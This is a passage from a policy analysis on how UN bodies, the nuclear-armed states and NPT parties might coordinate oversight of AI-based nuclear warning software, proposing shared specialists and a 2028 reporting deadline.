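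Kiribati, which helped put forward resolution 80/23, could not easily send a specialist to every meeting. Pacific island countries could share a specialist, and UNODA could collect written questions from governments that can't attend. Organisers could also schedule all the AI business of a two-week session within two or three days. Even with these measures, dividing the questions between forums would favour large foreign ministries.

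The worst outcome would be for each body to wait for another while officers keep using new warning software. The General Assembly could wait for the nuclear-armed states, those states could wait for the Shenzhen dialogue, and NPT parties could wait for all three.

A default date would make this harder. National reports would be due on 10 April 2028. If the five nuclear-armed states had published no common wording by then, each could be asked in Vienna to explain its own, and the sponsors of resolution 80/23 could propose the standing expert group that October. The IAEA could start staging container movements next year without waiting for any of them.
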